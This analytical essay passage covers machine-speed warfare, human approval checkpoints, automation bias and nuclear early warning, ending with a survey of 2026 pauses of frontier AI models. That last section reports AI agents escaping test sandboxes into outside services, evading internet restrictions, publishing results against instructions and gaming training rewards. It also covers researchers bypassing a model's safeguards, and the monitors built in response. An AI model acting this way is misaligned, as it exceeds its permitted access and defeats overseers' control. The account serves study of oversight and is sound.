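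Cyber defence is the closest match for a system that delays and automatic halts can safely slow. A company or ministry controls its own network, and its software can detect warning signs such as a laptop suddenly encrypting thousands of files. Automatically disconnecting that laptop interrupts one employee's work for an afternoon, but disconnecting the server that runs a hospital may do more harm than the attack. The defender therefore has to decide beforehand which machines the software may disconnect without human approval. Delays are also useful when the defender changes its own systems. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to a few thousand computers and waited an hour, it would probably have discovered the error before millions of machines crashed. But a halt stops only the defender's own systems, and switching off defensive software while an intruder is active helps the intruder.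 Retaliation against the attacker's computers can usually wait, especially since they may belong to somebody else.

In missile defence, the main difficulty is that a halted system can't stop incoming missiles. Scharre told Rodriguez that since at least the 1980s, countries have had automated systems for shooting down missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for people to respond. If a missile flying at 900 metres a second appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away, the crew has 30 seconds, and a five-second pause would use up a sixth of that. But if the target is a friendly aircraft, a pause could save it. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft by mistake. A warship's crew has to activate the automatic mode, so commanders can leave it off until they expect an attack. Like keeping a missile off alert, this limits accidents on ordinary days, but it doesn't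 prevent them once the mode is on. A narrower rule could block only certain shots, such as those at aircraft on a known civilian route, and leave the rest of the system running.

Drones on opposing sides meet almost none of these conditions. No authority commands both sides, and each side would measure the escalation with its own sensors and have reasons to distort the result. One country could limit its own drones, such as by capping the number of targets they may attack in a minute without new orders. This would resemble the pauses by private trading firms in 2010, except that those firms stopped to protect themselves, while drones that stop attacking may leave the troops beneath them exposed. Drones that hover during a pause also soon run out of power. A cap might still be worth having in a tense period before a war, when a government has more to fear from an accidental clash than from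 losing a skirmish.

### Whether war moves at machine speed

Some scholars doubt that the problem will arise on the scale that Scharre fears. Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that people have been predicting automated war for decades. War at machine speed, he writes, "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". AI has succeeded in business because companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise and laws that make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. War is rare and confusing, and the enemy tries to make it more confusing. Lindsay also expects automation to create work for people, as computers did in offices. They would have to repair the systems, supply them with data and coordinate them with everything else, so the organisation would set the pace however fast its software ran.

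He revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas objected that the software would have to work the first time, against weapons whose features the enemy could change at the time of an attack, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions. The same objection applies to a military circuit breaker. Financial exchanges have revised their limits repeatedly since 1987, often because the old ones had failed in a real crisis, but nobody could adjust an escalation metric through a series of real wars.

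Scharre accepts part of this. He expects the shift to take decades, and he told Rodriguez that most of the tens of thousands of drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled and did not cooperate with one another. The front lines there had hardly moved, partly because drones could spot any force that gathered for an attack. He also thinks logistics hold back physical war, and that the fastest and most dangerous automation will come in cyberwarfare. Even there, people have so far set some of the pace. Programmers wrote each of the several versions of Conficker, a worm that infected computers around the world. Scharre worries that future malware will adapt by itself.

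Lindsay's case is weaker for weapons already in flight. Supply lines do not slow down a missile that has left its silo, and under Blair's schedule a president has only seven minutes even without modern AI. Past disappointments are also limited evidence about recent systems, which have improved quickly. But Lindsay's argument does suggest where automatic halts might be useful. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly in settings with stable rules and good data. Whoever controls such a setting can usually find something to measure and a safe way to stop, so military circuit breakers would be easiest to build for supply depots and office networks, where a flash war is least likely to start.

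## Whether human approval or faster AI analysis gives people more time to decide

People hope to protect human judgement in two ways as machines get faster. The first is to require a person's approval before software takes a serious step. Armed forces can do this with their own software even if they can't agree with a rival on an automatic halt. The second is to speed up the software that collects and sorts information, which would leave the person more of the available time to decide.

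A human checkpoint lets a person take as long as the question needs if the action can wait. Otherwise, it only ensures that somebody decides before time runs out. The American nuclear launch sequence already requires the president's approval, and Blair's schedule allows seven minutes for that decision. Faster analysis could add to that time, but only if the president trusts the result.

In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates called on nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control" over their nuclear forces. The laureates separately asked these states to allow more time for judging whether information is reliable and whether to use force.

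### Promises and laws that require a person

According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024. The Chinese government's summary made the same point. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* called this the first step of its kind between the two countries, but said it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

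A month later the United States put a similar principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the promise to every nuclear-armed state. If a joint statement is too difficult, each leader could make the promise alone. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, treats the agreement with China as only a starting point. The agreement covers the last decision in a long chain, but not the software that supplies the information for that decision.

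The United States and China may have extended the principle to other weapons in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a narrower version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

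The first commitment would require a person to approve a drone's choice of which truck to hit, while the second might require no human decision beyond the general's order to start the offensive. According to the US broadcaster VOA, no written statement from the talks contains either version. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but the passage quoted in News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) repeats the older principle that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

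Civilian law is more specific. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military AI, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The overseer has to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and be able to override the output or stop the system. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The EU had planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026, but in July it postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

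California adopted a narrower rule in 2026 that bars employers from letting AI alone decide to fire somebody. An employer can easily take another day over such a decision, so human review can provide more time if somebody is free to use it.

### How many reviewers a checkpoint needs

The number of people a checkpoint needs depends on how many decisions arrive and how long each takes to review:

*reviewers needed = decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60*

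If a person takes three minutes to review each decision, a system that makes 1,000 decisions an hour needs 1,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 50 reviewers on duty. Covering all 168 hours of the week with staff who work 40 hours each takes about 50 × 168 ÷ 40 = 210 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Fifty reviewers who spend three minutes on each decision can check 1,000 an hour, with no time to spare. If the system produces 2,000 decisions in a busy hour, either 1,000 of them wait or the reviewers cut their time to 90 seconds each. At the usual 1,000 an hour, a manager who can afford only five reviewers is in effect giving each decision 18 seconds, whatever the official procedure requires.

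AI agents work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's internal agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, or about 1.3 million an hour. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take about 67,000 people working around the clock.

The operator could review fewer decisions. Checking 1% of the original 1,000 means ten reviews an hour, which would take one reviewer 30 minutes. The mistakes this misses depend on how the operator picks the 1%.

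Suppose one decision in 1,000 is harmful, so the system makes about one harmful decision an hour. A random sample of 1% would include one of these about every 100 hours, while the other 99 would go through. Random sampling works well for estimating how often a system goes wrong, or for discovering a fault that affects many decisions, but it prevents hardly any individual mistakes.

Most operators would therefore let software choose the riskiest decisions for review. Then

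*share of harmful decisions stopped = share flagged × share of those that the reviewer rejects*

If the software flags 80% of the harmful decisions and the reviewer rejects three-quarters of those, the checkpoint stops 60%. The other 40% take effect, and some kinds of harmful decision are more likely to get through than others. Software is likely to flag a large payment or one to an unfamiliar account, but to miss an ordinary-looking payment based on a false invoice. It may also approve a series of small steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, and someone who knows the rules can avoid being flagged by staying just inside them.

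Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked about 21,000 of those billion decisions. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 1,050 hours, which could be managed with one or two reviewers on duty at all times. The reviewers would learn a lot about whether the monitor blocks too many decisions, but nothing about the harmful ones it allows.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Many users of AI agents already decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests to run a test or edit a file probably deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But people who approve nearly every request may well stop reading them closely.

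Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent run without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That takes less effort, but it only works if the user notices a bad step in time to undo it.

To study automation bias in a military task, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to say whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and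 others as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also changed their answers more often when the pictures were harder, and less often if they had done well during practice. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures don't measure how often deferring to AI leads to a mistake.

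In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%.

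Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians followed it, giving up a correct answer they could have checked.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested an adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases after advice from a well-tested adviser and in 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Good training should have this effect, but the study can't show that training was the cause. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to doubt themselves. However, the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

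Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% looks too high because the analysis seems to count cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which would give about 524 trials, and the analysis includes 516.

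Rejecting good advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system.

Automation bias may get worse as AI improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an AI made one bad request in 10,000, a reviewer who handled 20 requests an hour would see a bad one about every 500 hours, or once in three months of full-time work, and it's hard to stay alert for that long.

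An incident from the spring of 2026 shows how a mistake can get past several people. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* summarises a CNN investigation of it. During the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which made the claim look like ordinary analysis. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when an official looked more closely and found the error.

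Human approval prevented a confrontation between the United States and China in this case, but only at the last moment. The official caught the error by examining what the report was based on. The people who prepared the operation presumably thought somebody had already checked it. More approvals would not have helped much if each person had read the same document.

### AI as a check on missile warnings

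Advocates of faster analysis hope AI can do some of this examining. Nuclear early warning is a demanding test of that idea because time is short and false alarms have happened.

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, thinks AI would add little speed to the American warning system, which already processes satellite and radar data quickly. He would instead train an algorithm on earlier false alerts to look for evidence that an alarm was false, and show that evidence to people under great pressure to believe the attack was real. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the existing system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

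Sankaran argues that people prevented disaster in past alarms by distrusting the data. He cites Stanislav Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general. When parts of the Soviet armed forces went on unusual alert during a 1983 NATO exercise called Able Archer, Perroots recommended against raising American readiness in response. An official report later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Sankaran wants officers who face similar decisions in the future to have better grounds than instinct.

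Some of the tools exist or are in development. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of real launches, or detect when a sensor starts producing strange readings.

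These tools would have helped with some of the Cold War alarms more than others. In June 1980, software could have detected at once that the numbers on the screens didn't match any plausible attack, although officers worked this out within minutes. In 1995, faster tracking might have shortened the eight minutes of doubt about the Norwegian rocket. But an AI that received only the simulated attack data of November 1979 would probably have classified it as a real attack. To find the error, it would have needed its own access to the radars.

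AI is also difficult to train for this task because developers have data from many missile tests but only a few serious false alarms and no nuclear missile attacks. Chatham House considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Agahi argues that software may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military knowledge needed to decide whether the launch is a threat.

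Even very accurate software would leave a president with a hard choice in a crisis. Suppose it correctly recognises 99% of false alarms but wrongly dismisses 5% of real attacks. Let *p* be the chance, before the software gives its verdict, that an attack is real. If it then reports a false alarm,

*remaining chance of an attack = 0.05p ÷ [0.05p + 0.99(1 − p)]*

On a calm day *p* might be 1%, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 2,000. In a severe crisis *p* might be 50%, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 21. That is much lower than one in two, but some presidents would still find it too high to ignore. The 5% is also invented, and nobody could measure the true figure without real attacks.

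The same software could mislead people in the other direction. If it reports on the calm day that an attack is real, there is only about a 49% chance that it is right. Real attacks are so unlikely on such a day that its rare false alarms are about as common as its correct warnings. A president who had heard that the software was 99% accurate might not realise this.

### How much time faster analysis saves

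In Blair's schedule, satellites and warning teams use the first four minutes after a Russian launch. Faster AI analysis could save at most those four minutes, giving the president 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. AI can't get the president's advisers on the phone sooner or make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, even instant analysis would leave no time to decide, because the remaining steps take a minute longer than the flight.

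The president and advisers may also use up the saved time on questions about the AI:

*time gained = minutes saved by AI − minutes spent questioning its output*

Suppose AI saves two minutes and reports that the warning is "87% likely to be false". If the president asks why, and the officers on the call spend three minutes trying and failing to explain how the software arrived at 87%, the president has one minute less to decide than without the AI. The president could save that time by not asking, but would then be accepting the output unchecked. Designers could reduce this problem by making the software report things that people can confirm quickly, for example that no radar has detected the missiles the satellites reported.

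Faster analysis can also give officials more to read. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, caution that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. An official who receives 30 reports in ten minutes has 20 seconds for each. A single summary of the reports would solve this, but the official would then depend on the software's choice of what to leave out.

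They also doubt that accurate information is enough. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran, which the United States could end sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. Some participants were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% of them preferred it to continuing the ground war. Others were told it would kill 2 million, and 27.6% of them preferred it. When participants later compared the two strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

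The casualty figures were the same throughout. People changed their minds because they were given a different list of options. A survey of the public is a poor guide to how a president would act, but the result still suggests that software drawing up options for leaders could make a terrible choice look moderate, even if every fact it presented were correct.

### When commanders use the saved time to act sooner

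In a nuclear attack, the warheads' arrival time sets the deadline, so a president can use any minutes saved by faster analysis to think. Most other fighting has no fixed deadline, and a commander who saves time may prefer to strike earlier.

Suppose a commander needs 20 minutes for analysis and 10 for judgement before an attack, and AI cuts the analysis to 5 minutes. The commander can now think for 25 minutes and still attack after 30, or think for 10 and attack after 15. If the enemy has the same software and is likely to choose 15 minutes, deliberating longer looks dangerous, so neither side gains time to think despite the faster analysis.

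In recent wars, armed forces seem to have mostly chosen speed. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sources to identify targets. In the war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and it helped them attack thousands of targets in a short period. In an earlier trial, 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they handled as many targets, they spent about a hundredth as much working time on each one. Much of the time saved had probably gone to clerical work, but some of it may have gone to noticing mistakes.

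Agahi cites a strike from the Iran war as a warning about AI assessments that nobody has adequately checked. The strike hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. One strike can't show whether slower analysis would have saved them, because armed forces also hit schools by mistake before they had AI.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have also tried to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Governments could also require a minimum time for those decisions. Armed forces might accept this for a planned attack on a building, but probably not for an attack on a missile launcher that is about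 to move.

### Why a government might want to remove the person

In some situations a leader might gain by giving up the power to choose, although both camps have so far assumed that leaders want to keep it. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. If a machine will carry out the threat automatically, the enemy can no longer count on the leader to back down at the last moment.

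In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how British members of parliament and two samples of the British public responded to Russian threats. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Some read a vague warning, some read an explicit nuclear threat that Russian leaders would carry out themselves, and some read one that an automated system would carry out. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons and whether Britain should give in.

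Explicit threats worked better than vague ones. Automated threats also worked better than human-controlled ones, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent" across their three studies. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, a Bulgarian news report, gives figures from their later article. More than 100 MPs and over 1,000 members of the public took part. With an automated threat, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence, though most people did not change their position.

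The experiment asked people to imagine a crisis, but in a real one ministers would have intelligence, allies and several days of argument to consider. The threat also had drawbacks for Russia, because it made the British public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending than a vague warning did. The public, but not the MPs, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. Still, even a modest advantage could tempt a government that was losing a confrontation.

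The Soviet Union built its partly automated system, Perimeter, for a different reason. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that the system was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. Once somebody switched it on, sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

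Perimeter may have given Soviet leaders more time. A leader who is sure that somebody will retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build a similar system to deter an attack on Washington. But such a system would keep leaders from rushing to launch only if they trusted it. It would also add a new way for a nuclear war to start by mistake, for example if an accidental explosion coincided with a communications failure.

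A government might be able to threaten others with an automated system it hasn't built. Fakti.bg reports that Schwartz and Horowitz also worry about this kind of bluff, since an enemy might back down because it was unsure whether the system existed. Other countries can't inspect the software, so they would have trouble disproving a claim that the system exists or confirming a promise to keep people in control.

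## The view that AI models can be stood down: the pauses and withdrawals of 2026

People who think AI models can be stood down argue mainly from what happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic took some of their most advanced systems out of service at least five times that year, once because of a government order, and later restarted most of what they had stopped. These cases are evidence against the idea that halting an AI system amounts to disarmament, which companies would be expected to almost never agree to.

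| Case | What stopped | What kept running | How long | Who decided | What allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, before July | Staff use of the model | OpenAI's other models | Undisclosed | OpenAI | New tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in | Some training of its next models | Customer products, other research | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI | Better isolation and monitoring |
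| Anthropic after its July disclosures | Outside cyber tests, riskier training | Public models, other training | Several weeks for most of the training | Anthropic | Software that blocks escapes, rules for testers |
| OpenAI in September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Apparently, customer products | Up to 11 days | OpenAI | Repairs and simulated attacks |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | All use | Anthropic's other models | 18 days until the controls ended, 19 until general access returned | US Department of Commerce, then Anthropic | A new safeguard and the end of export controls |

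### Halts inside the companies

OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model often looked for ways around restrictions that would have made earlier models give up. In one case it posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

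OpenAI withdrew the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can together lead to something nobody would approve. When engineers replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. The company restored limited access some weeks before it described all this on 20 July.

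The model had already published an improvement in a public contest for training small language models, and withdrawing the model could not undo that. OpenAI quickly took the entry down, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

The next, larger halt came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on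 the latest models it meant to release.

Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned training run was delayed until 28 August, at least four weeks after the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

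The restarted work runs under permanent checks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A nuclear alarm instead puts pressure on a president to launch, because the silo missiles can be destroyed during the wait.

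On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during three cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped outside evaluations of this kind on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also switched off its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks used in training, for several weeks.

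Before restarting, Anthropic built software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to commit to stricter isolation and live monitoring. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training were running again, but some environments stayed off until a person could review them or better software was ready. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls this halt similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller. Anthropic did not say how much of its training had stopped, so the difference in size is hard to confirm.

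Outsiders learned about these halts late. In mid-August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's pause. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused. Both companies had probably stopped something for part of August, when only OpenAI appeared to have done so.

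### The September halt

In September an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would never resume training that model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's decision to halt all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running an existing model, so the halt went well beyond training.

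Reports give different dates for the incident. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), gives 20 September. So does *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the news agency IANS's account of the company's first report. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps a dropped zero.

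The length of the halt supports the same conclusion. Training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Counting from 2 September would give 29 days. The wider halt may have been slightly shorter than 11 days, because OpenAI decided on it some time after stopping the first run.

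Customers seem to have kept their service, since OpenAI later described what it had restarted as training and "internal inference", and it held a developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the halt. Some powerful models also kept running inside the company, where OpenAI tested its defences by telling teams of agents, running on what it called its "most cyber-capable models", to attack its research systems. Workers can check a missile's safety switch without launching the missile, but OpenAI apparently had to run capable agents to find out whether it could contain them.

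The exercise found far more than the original gap. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for tasks such as record-keeping. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that "almost every one of these services" had weaknesses that gave the agents some internet access. OpenAI says that none of the routes was easy to exploit without its monitors noticing, and that it made repairs before restarting.

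News reports stressed that training had resumed without internet access. The September agent should already have been working offline with a stored copy of the web, so the change was mostly stronger enforcement. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI wants better safeguards before it allows broader access, but that the company did not say what they would be.

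OpenAI also decided for itself that it was safe to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

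### Claude Fable 5 and its users

Claude Fable 5 is the most important case because the public was already using it. Anthropic released it on 9 June with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's notice that the department had lifted the controls.

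The order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they lived. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If companies install them, a similar order could leave American users unaffected.

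The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same weaknesses. The company had an interest in saying so, but others also objected. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology site, reported that researchers had signed open letters demanding the models' return, and that members of Congress from both parties had asked for the order's legal justification.

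Users could meanwhile switch to Anthropic's other models, which all stayed available, or to a competitor's. It is unclear how many did. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and most could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. The case shows that a government can remove a leading model from public use almost at once, but it gives little evidence of what would happen to a hospital or bank that had used the same model for a year.

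Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and general access returned the next day, although customers who used it through other companies' cloud services waited longer. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

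Anthropic needed only a day to restore Fable 5 once it had permission. A de-alerted missile needs hours or weeks of physical work, but the owner of a suspended AI model only has to load it onto servers again, so the length of a stand-down depends mostly on who has the power to end it. The government had that power over Fable 5. In the other four cases, the company that wanted to restart also decided when it was safe.

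### Slower and narrower releases

A company can also hold a model back before release. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of what it might be able to do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

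The delay was short. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI announced the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it would slow down. But the release was narrower than usual. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

OpenAI also built halts for individual tasks into the public version. If a monitor detects signs that Astra is doing something unauthorised, it pauses the task, and ChatGPT may prompt the user to review the action before continuing. When customers' own software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly long tasks.

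The case for releasing Astra rested largely on OpenAI's own tests. In one, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none. Outsiders have to take such figures largely on trust. Forlini found that OpenAI had changed several of Astra's published benchmark results soon after the announcement, some in its favour, though the changed results were not necessarily safety results.

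OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A caption in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions fears of the newest ChatGPT model "going rogue", presumably referring to the same decision. Customers lost nothing they already had, but the decision is a stronger example of restraint than the earlier delay to Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over the model's behaviour in tests.

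### Halts after an incident and restrictions before one

Advocates of de-alerting want to act before the first mistaken launch, whereas all five AI halts came after something had gone wrong, or at least somebody had reported a problem. Four of them mostly stopped training, testing or staff use, so they provide little evidence about whether society could do without AI that it uses every day.

The halts came late partly because the companies did not foresee the problems. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". OpenAI's tests had also missed what its long-running model would do.

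Advocates of de-alerting want missiles off alert all the time because nobody knows when the next false alarm will come. The closest equivalent in AI is therefore a restriction that stays in force on ordinary days, such as training models offline or limiting who can use Astra's most dangerous skills. These measures resemble a missile's pinned safety switch more than a halt does. Both reduce what a model can do by mistake, whatever the cause, while letting most customers carry on working.

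Anthropic also acted before its July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time, its product teams stopped developing most new features, and about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work. Trouble in training prompted the February and April stops, before anyone outside the company had come to harm. The freeze did not prevent the July incidents, and Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to them.

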